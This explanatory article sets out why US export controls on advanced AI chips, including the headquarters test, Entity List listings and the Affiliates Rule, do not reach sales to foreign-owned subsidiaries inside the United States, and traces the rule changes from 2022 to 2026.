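# Why US export controls on AI chips do not cover sales to foreign-owned companies inside the United States

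## What do US export controls on AI chips restrict?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require a company to get a government licence before sending the most powerful data-centre processors to certain countries or buyers. They date from October 2022, and their main aim is to keep China from building up the computing power needed for advanced artificial intelligence. A seller in California needs a licence to ship such a processor to Shanghai or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo. It generally doesn't need one to sell the processor to the same company's subsidiary in California, because the rules cover goods that leave the United States or change hands abroad, and this sale takes place entirely within California.

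### From designer to data centre

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor, or a server containing one, that is powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090 (chips) or 4A090 (computers containing them) in the government's list of controlled goods. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are examples. These processors do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model.

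The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which is high enough to fall under 3A090 on TPP alone. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists two lower thresholds, 2,400 and 1,600. Whether 3A090 covers a chip in that range also depends on its performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the area of the silicon.

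An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia and AMD design their processors but do not fabricate them. A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, makes the silicon, and a packaging company mounts it with its memory and tests the result. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then install the finished processors, often eight to a machine. Customers buy the servers directly from the maker or through a distributor or reseller, and freight forwarders and warehouses hold the machines along the way. The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may use them itself or rent them out by the hour.

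Government attention has spread to later stages of this chain. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with the early stages, the foundries and packagers. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* that enforcement now also affects forwarders, banks and data-centre operators. The late stages matter most for a sale to a foreign-owned company in the United States. The chips may well have come from Taiwan, but once the server is in an American warehouse, it can pass from maker to distributor to reseller to customer without crossing another border.

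### Who makes the rules

According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the President power to regulate exports of sensitive goods and technology. The act directed the President to use that power mainly through the Commerce Department. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, where 3A090 and 4A090 appear.

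According to GAO, the statute lets Commerce require licences for exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country.

BIS has issued nearly all its major chip rules as interim final rules, which bind companies at once or within weeks, with public comment afterwards. Companies complained that this left them no time to prepare. In the preamble to its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) answered that a six-month delay the year before would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on the equipment being restricted. Because BIS can issue rules this quickly, they change often, and exporters have at times struggled to tell which parts were in force.

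### The four questions behind a licence

An item can be "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction, and still not need a licence. Whether it needs one depends on the facts of the transaction, which BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* presents as questions.

To classify an item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. The exporter may do this without asking BIS, but it is still liable if it misclassifies the item and ships it without a required licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a catch-all class, EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most destinations without a licence.

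The controls depend on the country of ultimate destination, so a stopover in a third country makes no difference. For most controlled goods, the exporter checks the Country Chart, a grid in which an X beside a country means a licence is required. For advanced AI chips, the regulations specify the destinations directly, mostly by referring to lists of countries. The most important list is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

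The restrictions depend partly on who will receive the chip. BIS keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of parties to whom nobody may ship controlled items without a licence. Advanced AI chips are also subject to the headquarters test, which requires a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the chip is going to Japan or France.

US export controls require a licence for certain uses of AI chips, whoever the recipient is. The classic example is work on weapons of mass destruction. Since November 2026, these uses have also included data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over a network.

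BIS adds a fifth category, conduct, which covers people who finance, contract for or forward freight to a weapons project. It is rarely relevant to AI chips.

Exporters can sell chips that require a licence if BIS approves their application. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. This policy can change even if the licence requirement does not. In January 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the agency began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, subject to conditions.

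All of these questions apply only when there is a shipment. In BIS's summary of the regulations' general prohibitions, the one on controlled goods covers their "export and reexport" to listed countries, and the one on forbidden users and uses covers "export or reexport" to them. Even if an American distributor knows that a company in San Jose is Chinese-owned, the headquarters test does not restrict selling it a server, because the test applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the sale is none of these.

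### The chip rules since 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October 2022. It created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required a licence to send the items in them to China. It also controlled related software and technology, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* explains. BIS imposed the controls for military reasons, and later wrote that AI models trained on such chips can help to design weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. At this stage, the licence requirement for the chips depended on the destination country, so a Chinese company could still take delivery at a subsidiary outside China.

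The second rule, issued in October 2023, dealt with that. Lawyers often call it the November rule because it took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS simplified the technical definition in 3A090 and extended the licence requirement from China to a much longer list of countries, which excluded close allies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) notes that the rule also introduced the headquarters test, at first as a control on end users. The test closed the route through a subsidiary in a third country but did not change the route through a subsidiary in the United States.

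In its last days, the Biden administration expanded the controls much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with easier terms for some. It also introduced the first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to GAO, the rule formally took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

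On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". This did not repeal the rule, although many people thought it did, and Morrison Foerster describes the rule as "rescinded" that month. Commerce told GAO that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking removed it, and GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it.

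The distinction had practical consequences because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for some items into a different section of the regulations, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the pause in enforcing the rule also covered the test. BIS left this unclear for a year, then confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the test had applied all along.

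The formal end came in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and took effect on 19 November. The worldwide licence requirement went. In its place, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored the earlier country lists and added five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to those five need no licence under the new provision if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. Headquarters can therefore now excuse a shipment as well as block one. (Readers who look up the text will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where older rules have "AI". An executive order changed the term, and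 the chips are the same.)

### What can happen after a domestic sale

In a domestic sale, the seller, buyer and chip are all in the United States. If the buyer is the American subsidiary of a Chinese or other foreign company, the sale may still look ordinary to the seller, because the invoice and delivery addresses are both American. How the law treats the sale depends largely on where the chip goes next, and there are three possibilities.

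**(a) The chip stays and the buyer uses it in the United States.** For example, the subsidiary might install its servers in Virginia and train models on them. No chip has left the country, so no licence requirement for exporting chips applies, but the foreign parent may gain much of what a data centre at home would have given it. This raises the question of whether the controls are meant to protect the hardware or the computing power it provides. BIS has begun to address this question for data centres abroad, reasoning that a company that cannot buy the chips should not be able to rent them in bulk either. The answer is less settled for data centres inside the United States. The chip may also not stay in the country permanently, since a server can work for years and the buyer can move it or sell it.

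**(b) The buyer exports the chip to a place and a recipient for which no licence is needed.** A subsidiary in Texas might resell surplus servers to a German-owned data centre in Frankfurt. As the exporter, the subsidiary must then answer all four questions. The answers must hold at the moment of shipment, and they can change quickly. In July 2026, BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips in that country without a licence. A shipment to a Malaysian-owned company on 18 November 2026 came under a worldwide requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, but a day later the same shipment needed a licence under a rule that BIS intends to enforce. Even if the export to Germany was lawful, sending the chip on to China would be a reexport, which needs its own licence.

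**(c) Someone exports the chip illegally.** In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with shipping advanced chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors allege they worked through their own California company, ALX Solutions, which Morrison Foerster reports was formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, a larger case involving at least $160 million worth of chips, a network allegedly used straw purchasers and US warehouses to make some of the goods appear to be for US customers.

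The smuggler in such a case has clearly broken the law, though that may be hard to prove. The seller's liability is less clear, because the sale needed no licence and the buyer may have lied about what would happen to the chips. Whether the seller broke the law depends on what it knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, when it handed them over.

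## Why is a sale inside the United States not an export?

A sale inside the United States is not an export because US law defines the export of goods as sending them out of the country. The definition does not depend on the buyer's nationality or ownership. The controls also cover "reexport" and "transfer (in-country)", but these terms apply to goods that have already left the United States, so neither covers a handover between two companies in California. A few acts inside the country count as exports, but they involve technical information, software and spacecraft.

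### Where each controlled act takes place

BIS has jurisdiction over an AI chip in California even when no one needs a licence for it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the EAR) covers everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through between two foreign countries and goods in foreign trade zones, which customs law treats as outside the country for tariff purposes. A server built in Taiwan is therefore subject to the EAR once it reaches a warehouse in Los Angeles, if it wasn't already.

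A chip usually stays under the EAR after it leaves the United States. American-made goods remain subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, and so do many foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment, under BIS's foreign direct product rules. The rule for advanced chips applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

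This jurisdiction has little immediate effect on an owner who keeps the chip in the country. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, people may carry out transactions without a licence "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement". A distributor in San Jose can therefore sell a server to a Chinese-owned company as long as no rule requires a licence.

The chip rules require licences for exports, reexports and transfers (in-country), which ECRA defines in 50 U.S.C. 4801. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the term also covers similar releases of technology or source code. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS uses nearly identical definitions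 in sections 734.13, 734.14 and 734.16 of the EAR, but adds a provision on spacecraft to the definitions of export and reexport.

The controls on a physical chip therefore cover only acts that take it across a border or happen once it is abroad, so they do not cover a sale from San Jose to Los Angeles.

Under Section 734.18, shipping goods between the states, Puerto Rico, the Northern Mariana Islands and other US territories is not an export. Driving a server across the border from San Diego to Tijuana is an export, but a company can send the same server from Los Angeles to Saipan, in the Northern Marianas, without exporting it, even though Saipan is much closer to Shanghai than to California.

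### How "transfer" got its present meaning

The term "transfer (in-country)" is confusing because, in ordinary English, a sale from one Californian company to another is a transfer within a country. Older reference material adds to the confusion. The University of Washington's glossary entry *Transfer* defines the word as a shipment, transmission or release to any person "either within the United States or outside the United States". Someone who stopped reading there might conclude that selling a chip to a neighboring company is a regulated transfer.

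That wording comes from a 2008 rule, BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR*. BIS had been using "transfer" alone in many places where it meant a handover abroad. To fix this, it defined "transfer" broadly, in the words the university still uses, and explained that the term "merely refers to a conveyance of items". It separately defined "transfer (in-country)" as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another "outside the United States within a single foreign country". The university's entry includes this second definition directly after the first.

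In the same rule, BIS replaced "transfer" with "transfer (in-country)" in more than a dozen places in the regulations, including the controls on missile and chemical weapons uses. BIS therefore took the broad word out of the main licence requirements at the same time as it wrote the broad definition. A definition has legal effect only where a rule uses the defined word, so the 2008 definition covered domestic handovers without creating a licence requirement for them.

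One provision in the 2008 rule, General Prohibition Ten, kept the unqualified word "transfer". It bars people from selling, transferring or otherwise dealing in goods when they know that an export violation has occurred or is coming. It can apply to a domestic seller, but because it requires knowledge of a violation, it doesn't turn ordinary domestic sales into controlled transfers.

In the discussion around the 2008 rule, BIS argued that it needed the in-country control because a foreign owner could otherwise knowingly pass goods to a missile or chemical weapons project in the same country. The only public commenter objected that the control applied American law abroad and that BIS couldn't enforce it. BIS answered that its jurisdiction follows the item, and that it had officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, New Delhi and Moscow to check how buyers were using American goods. The commenter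 raised no objection about sales inside the United States.

BIS published the present definitions of all three terms on 3 June 2016. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* now defines the term as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country". It no longer requires a handover from one person to another, as the 2008 definition did. If a company in Malaysia switches its own server from weather forecasting to missile design, it has made an in-country transfer, even though the server hasn't moved or changed owner. If the company only moves the server to another of its warehouses, it probably hasn't made one.

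The change kept the restriction to foreign countries, and "transfer (in-country)" still excludes domestic sales, as it did in 2008. Congress used almost the same words as BIS when it passed ECRA in 2018, so the restriction is in both the statute and the regulations.

### One server, four handovers

Suppose a distributor in San Jose sells a server containing eight H200 chips to the Los Angeles subsidiary of a company based in Beijing. The subsidiary ships it to a sister company in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to a Malaysian-owned data-centre operator in the same city. The operator then sends it to a customer in Shenzhen. The table shows the legal position of each transfer under the rules that took effect on 19 November 2026.

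| Handover | Legal category | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose distributor to Chinese-owned buyer in Los Angeles | Domestic sale, which is not an export, reexport or transfer (in-country) | Generally no | The server stays in the United States |
| Los Angeles buyer to its sister company in Kuala Lumpur | Export | Yes | Malaysia is a listed destination, and the recipient's ultimate parent is in Beijing |
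| Sister company to Malaysian-owned operator, both in Kuala Lumpur | Transfer (in-country) | Yes | The requirement for Malaysia also covers a change of user within the country |
| Kuala Lumpur operator to customer in Shenzhen | Reexport | Yes | China is in Country Group D:5 |

The first and third handovers are commercially similar, since in each a company sells a server to another company in the same country. The Malaysian sale needs a licence, although the buyer isn't Chinese-owned, because the November rule covers shipments "to or within" Malaysia and four other countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. The buyer in the American sale is Chinese-owned, but no licence requirement covers a change of user within the United States.

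The export to Kuala Lumpur needs a licence because Malaysia has been a controlled destination since November 2026. The headquarters test also requires a licence, as it would have in earlier years, because the recipient has a Chinese parent.

For the last step, the operator in Kuala Lumpur would have to apply to BIS for a license even though it is a Malaysian company sending a Taiwanese-built server to China. The application could succeed, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of the H200.

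The table also assumes that each buyer decides for itself where the server goes next. If the Los Angeles subsidiary intended from the start to send the server through Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, section 734.13 treats the first shipment as an export to China, with Malaysia as a stop on the way. Splitting the journey into several invoices doesn't change its legal destination, but it can make that destination much harder for investigators to prove.

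The American seller may still need a licence after a domestic sale if it later sends a software key abroad. Some equipment needs such a key, which is a code that activates it or renews the right to use it. Under section 734.19, sending the key abroad requires the same authorisation as sending the equipment. If the San Jose distributor sold the server domestically and then emailed a key for it to the sister company in Kuala Lumpur, the distributor would be exporting the key and would need a licence.

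### The headquarters test

Under the headquarters test, which BIS introduced in November 2023, the exporter has to trace the recipient's ownership up to its "ultimate parent". A Singaporean company owned by a Dutch holding company that belongs to a group in Hangzhou counts as Chinese for this purpose.

The test can be hard to apply because BIS left the term "headquarters" vague. When it later corrected the 2023 rules, it still gave no guidance on how to determine where a company has its headquarters, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*. Some cases are obvious, but a company might have its registered office in Singapore, its chief executive in California and most of its engineers in Shenzhen.

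The test began as a control on end users in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it into section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the move affected the ".a" items, which are the more powerful chips in 3A090 and the computers that contain them. BIS later decided not to enforce that rule, and therefore cast doubt on the test for the strongest chips, while the control on weaker ones remained in section 744.23.

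In the guidance, issued on 31 May 2026, BIS wrote that the test still applied to ".a" items for "all destinations outside the United States". BIS reasoned that the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the agency's promise not to enforce covered only the requirements the rule had added. Exporters then asked whether the guidance covered servers as well as loose chips. BIS replied on 17 June that it did, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

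The licence requirement covers only destinations "outside the United States". If a Beijing company has subsidiaries in Los Angeles and Kuala Lumpur, the test treats the ultimate parent of both as Chinese, but only the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary is at a covered destination. This limit already followed from the definitions of export, reexport and transfer (in-country). The guidance, which was written to remove doubt about how far the test extends, made it explicit.

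### Were sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad lawful in the meantime?

The guidance started an argument about shipments in the year before it. Between May 2025 and May 2026, some sellers apparently shipped advanced chips without licences to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Nobody has published a reliable count. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one person in the chip supply chain estimated that the number of chips was in the hundreds of thousands. Reuters also saw an unsigned, undated paper circulating among Washington policy experts, which warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

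Some Trump administration officials feared that these purchases had been legal, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Blackwell is a newer and more powerful generation of Nvidia chips than the H200. On 2 June 2026, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting such chips reach Chinese companies through outdated rules. BIS denied that there had been a gap, and a spokesperson told reporters that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

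Exporters who thought the sales were lawful had a reasonable argument. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the May 2025 press release as announcing "a rescission" of the AI Diffusion Rule, which by then contained the headquarters test for the strongest chips. An exporter who looked in the test's original place in June 2025 would not have found it for those chips, and for a year BIS did nothing publicly to correct the impression that the sales were lawful.

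But the argument shows only that exporters were confused, not that the sales were lawful. BIS had not yet repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, whose text required a licence to send these chips almost anywhere, including to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that shortly before the guidance appeared, GAO decided that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress and to the head of GAO that its non-enforcement policy required. BIS's promise not to enforce the licence requirement did not remove it, and BIS says the promise never covered these buyers. The Next Web reports both that Chinese companies could buy "legally and without a licence" and that the requirement had "technically been in force" throughout. The regulations support the second statement much better.

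Greenberg Traurig takes a similar view and warns of "inadvertent violations" by companies that misread the pause. Such a company might still argue that BIS gave it no fair warning, which could strongly affect whether and how severely the government punishes it. That defence would be weaker for a company that BIS had contacted directly. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. The server makers and distributors that sell Nvidia's chips may not have received the same notice. AMD did not answer Reuters' questions.

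BIS's treatment of the chips already abroad suggests that it thought some of the sales had broken the rules. The guidance allows "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Baker McKenzie reads it as a limited exception to General Prohibition Ten, which would otherwise bar the operators from knowingly using illegally exported goods, and notes that BIS never defined a "bona fide operator". The operators would not have needed this relief if the original sales had been lawful.

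The guidance also points companies to the procedure for self-reporting violations, which Greenberg Traurig takes as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. The November 2026 rule then removed the text that had caused the trouble. In the rule, BIS describes the headquarters test as an existing requirement and bases its new remote-access controls on it. This settles the question for future shipments, but companies still have to decide whether to report earlier ones.

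The episode concerned a gap in the controls abroad, which BIS says never legally existed. The guidance did not change the rules for foreign-owned subsidiaries inside the United States, so the controls still do not cover sales to them.

### Acts inside the country that do count as exports

Under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export". Technology means, roughly, the information needed to design, make or use an item. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. A release can happen in conversation, in writing, or when someone inspects an item closely enough to learn the controlled information.

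Handing over a chip is not a deemed export. Suppose the Los Angeles subsidiary employs a Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa. If an American supplier delivers an H200 server to this engineer, no export has taken place, because nothing has left the country. But if the supplier emails the engineer the chip's confidential circuit designs, it has made a deemed export to China. The server's driver software generally arrives as object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed export rule does not cover.

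Unlike the headquarters test, the rule depends on the engineer's own status. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If a German engineer at the same subsidiary received the designs, the supplier would be exporting them to Germany, even though the employer is Chinese. A Chinese engineer on a work visa at Nvidia is a foreign person even though the employer is American. Citizens and permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons, and neither is a company incorporated there, whoever owns it. A supplier can therefore send technology to the Los Angeles subsidiary itself, but it makes a deemed export if the technology reaches a Chinese employee on a temporary visa.

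The EAR do not cover information that anyone can obtain. A professor can discuss published chip designs with foreign students, and researchers can share the results of basic research that they intend to publish.

A release that counts as an export does not always need a licence. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor in an AI chip. It required a licence to send the related technology to China but exempted deemed exports, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, contains a similar exemption for technology used in certain chipmaking equipment. An American company can therefore show this technology to a Chinese engineer in Texas without the licence it would need to send the same files to Shenzhen.

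Section 734.17 defines export separately for encryption software. Under this definition, which covers both source code and object code, a transfer inside the United States "to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country" is an export. The section does not define "affiliate". An office of a foreign government would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a state-owned company would. The provision covers only software, so it does not apply to a server, even one that can encrypt data.

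Spacecraft are the only physical objects for which a change of ownership or control inside the United States can be an export. Under section 734.13, a person in the United States exports a spacecraft by transferring its registration, control or ownership to a person in, or a national of, a D:5 country. For certain spacecraft that service or assemble other spacecraft, the rule extends to nationals of every foreign country. An American company that sold an orbiting satellite to a Chinese citizen living in Los Angeles would therefore be exporting it, even if both sides signed the contract there.

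Satellites are likely treated differently because they don't cross borders the way other goods do. Section 734.18 excludes launching something into space from the definition of an export. If shipment abroad were the only test, a company could launch a satellite from Florida and sell it in orbit to a Chinese buyer without exporting it. Chips sit in warehouses and data centres, so BIS can wait to apply its controls until someone ships them abroad.

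The spacecraft provision shows that an export rule can cover the sale of an object to a buyer inside the country. BIS has written nothing similar for chips. Even if BIS copied the wording, the new rule might not cover the typical Chinese-owned buyer in California, because the provision refers to nationals of a D:5 country and, unlike the headquarters test, does not mention parent companies.

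## Do blacklists reach a foreign company's American subsidiary?

The main US export blacklist, the Entity List, does not cover a foreign company's American subsidiary. BIS cannot put a company incorporated in the United States on the list, and a listing restricts only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A company in China can therefore be on the list while its subsidiary in California buys Nvidia's best chips without a licence. BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023. Inspur's Californian arm, now called Aivres, has since exported billions of dollars' worth of equipment to Southeast Asia, much of it to provide computing power to Chinese companies.

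### What a listing does

BIS can list a company without proving a crime. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the agency needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The rule's examples include obstructing a BIS check on how a buyer is using American goods and conduct that might lead to an export violation.

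Once a company is listed, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers (in-country) certain items to it needs a licence. Its entry specifies which items are covered and how BIS will review applications. For Huawei, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that could otherwise go to China without a licence, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. Licence exceptions don't apply unless the entry allows them.

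The requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee (a company that receives the goods along the way), the ultimate consignee or the end user. These roles do not include the exporter, so on the face of the rule, a company's own listing would not require it to get a licence to ship goods from the United States to an unlisted customer.

A listing is also much narrower than the Treasury Department's strictest sanctions, which, as National Law Review points out, block all dealings with their target. BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) told companies that they could pay Huawei, accept its money and import its phones. But they could not send a phone back for repair without a licence, because that would be an export.

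Press reports often omit this distinction. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* says that companies "cannot sell goods to those listed" without a licence. This is a fair summary for a sale from California to China, but it is wrong for a sale within California.

### Why BIS cannot list an American company

Section 744.11 bars BIS from using its listing power on "any U.S. person". The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already contained this bar, years before the chip controls.

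Section 772.1 of the EAR defines a US person, for this purpose, to include citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and any company organised under US federal or state law. The definition does not depend on ownership, so a Delaware company wholly owned by Huawei would be a US person, as Aivres is.

BIS probably could not solve this by deleting the sentence from its own rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) recounts that ECRA authorises the agency to keep a list of "foreign persons and end uses" that threaten national security or foreign policy, and to restrict exports, reexports and in-country transfers to them. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, so listing one would likely take an act of Congress.

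BIS had no power to list Aivres, Inspur's American subsidiary, when it added six more Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List in March 2025. According to Reuters, five of the six were in China and one was in Taiwan. Asia Times notes that BIS did not name Aivres and calls the gap a loophole in the Entity List rules, which might lead a reader to conclude that BIS had overlooked the company or decided to spare it. BIS was able to list Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation by the Justice Department, in late November 2026 because Megaspeed is based in Singapore.

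BIS can also act against suspected fronts without listing them. Under section 744.11, it may notify a company that a licence is needed to ship specified items to a party that may be an "agent, front, or shell company" for a listed party. BIS may also require a licence for a single export if there is an unacceptable risk that the export is meant to get around a listing.

Nothing in the section prevents BIS from sending such a notice to a US company. BIS could, for example, tell Aivres that it needs a licence for its next shipment to a particular data centre in Malaysia. But it could not use a notice to stop Nvidia from selling to Aivres in California, because notices cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

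### What BIS told Huawei's suppliers

In May 2019, BIS blacklisted Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, and in August it added 46 more. BIS (2019) described both groups of affiliates as "non-U.S. affiliates". Huawei also had offices in the United States, and its suppliers wanted to know whether they could still sell to those offices.

In its published answers, BIS said suppliers would "need to conduct due diligence" to find out whether the items "will or are intended to be exported to Huawei" or a listed affiliate. It referred them to its guidance on red flags and suggested looking at the type of item, its end use and the quantity.

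BIS gave a plain yes to several related questions, such as whether companies could pay Huawei, but neither a yes nor a no to this one. Its answer makes sense only if some sales to Huawei's American offices were lawful without a licence, since otherwise there would be no reason to investigate where the goods were going. A supplier could presumably sell Huawei's Californian office computers for its staff to use there. An order for several thousand network processors would call for more questions if there were no sign of a laboratory or data centre to put them in.

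The answer comes from official guidance rather than a regulation, and that guidance concerns only Huawei. But its reasoning should apply to any listed company, because the definitions it relies on are the same for all of them.

BIS took a similar position in 2023 on Inspur subsidiaries that were not blacklisted. These then included Inspur Electronic Information Industry, a Shenzhen-traded company with the same corporate address as its blacklisted parent. Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson as saying that "shipments to related entities constitute a 'red flag' due to the risk of diversion". A red flag obliges the seller to look more closely but does not put the related company on the blacklist.

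### Denial orders

BIS has another blacklist that can include American companies. It lists people and companies under denial orders, which take away their right to take part in exports. BIS can issue a denial order as a penalty for breaking the export rules or after a criminal conviction. It can also issue a temporary order, for up to 180 days at a time, to prevent an imminent violation.

The standard order bars the denied person from taking part in any transaction involving an item subject to the EAR that is "exported or to be exported" from the United States. It also bars everyone else from helping the denied person acquire an item that has left or will leave the country. Nor may they obtain an item from the denied person inside the United States if they know, or have reason to know, that it is going abroad.

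The words "to be exported" bring some domestic sales under a denial order. If BIS issued such an order against a Californian exporter, a distributor in San Jose could not sell that exporter servers it knew were bound for Malaysia, even though the sale would take place entirely in California. If the exporter were on the Entity List instead, the same sale would need no licence. Even under a denial order, the distributor could sell the exporter a server that would stay in Virginia.

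A denial order would therefore restrict a company that buys servers in the United States and ships them abroad far more than a listing would. BIS can also extend an order to related companies if necessary to prevent evasion. But a denial order requires a violation, a conviction or an imminent violation, while a listing requires only a reasonable belief that the company poses a risk. A US subsidiary that exports only where the rules allow gives BIS no grounds for a denial order.

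### The Affiliates Rule

For most of the Entity List's history, a listing applied only to the companies BIS named. When BIS listed Huawei, the licence requirements did not apply to separately incorporated affiliates that were not on the list (White & Case, 2019). A listed company could form a new subsidiary abroad and buy through it until BIS found out and listed the subsidiary too.

BIS tried to end this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a Malaysian firm if two listed companies each owned a quarter of it.

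The rule was in force for about six weeks. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea that autumn, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. In return, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, China suspended its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) warned that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the rule is not in force, but it will return in January if BIS does not act again.

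The rule would probably not cover a US subsidiary even then. In its summary of the rule, BIS (2025) refers to "any entity" that listed parties own, which could by itself include a company in California. Law firms have read the rule more narrowly. Egan and colleagues describe it as covering "certain foreign entities", Blank Rome refers to "non-U.S. entities", and Lowenstein Sandler to "foreign affiliates". The narrow reading is better because the rule extends the restrictions of a list that BIS may not use against US persons.

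The broad reading would make little difference to a domestic sale. Even if the rule covered a Chinese-owned company in Los Angeles, suppliers would need a licence to export to it, but a delivery from San Jose is not an export.

The Affiliates Rule also has less effect on advanced AI chips than on other goods, because the headquarters test already requires a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Japan. The rule would add cases the test might miss, such as a joint venture with no single parent or a subsidiary of a listed company based in Singapore.

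### How Inspur's Californian arm kept buying

Before 2023, Inspur's business in California used the Inspur name. In August 2023, five months after BIS put the parent on the list, Inspur Electronic Information Industry called its wholly owned American distributor Aivres Systems in an interim report. The distributor was named Inspur Systems in an earlier filing. In its next annual report, in April 2024, the company mentioned neither Aivres nor any American operations.

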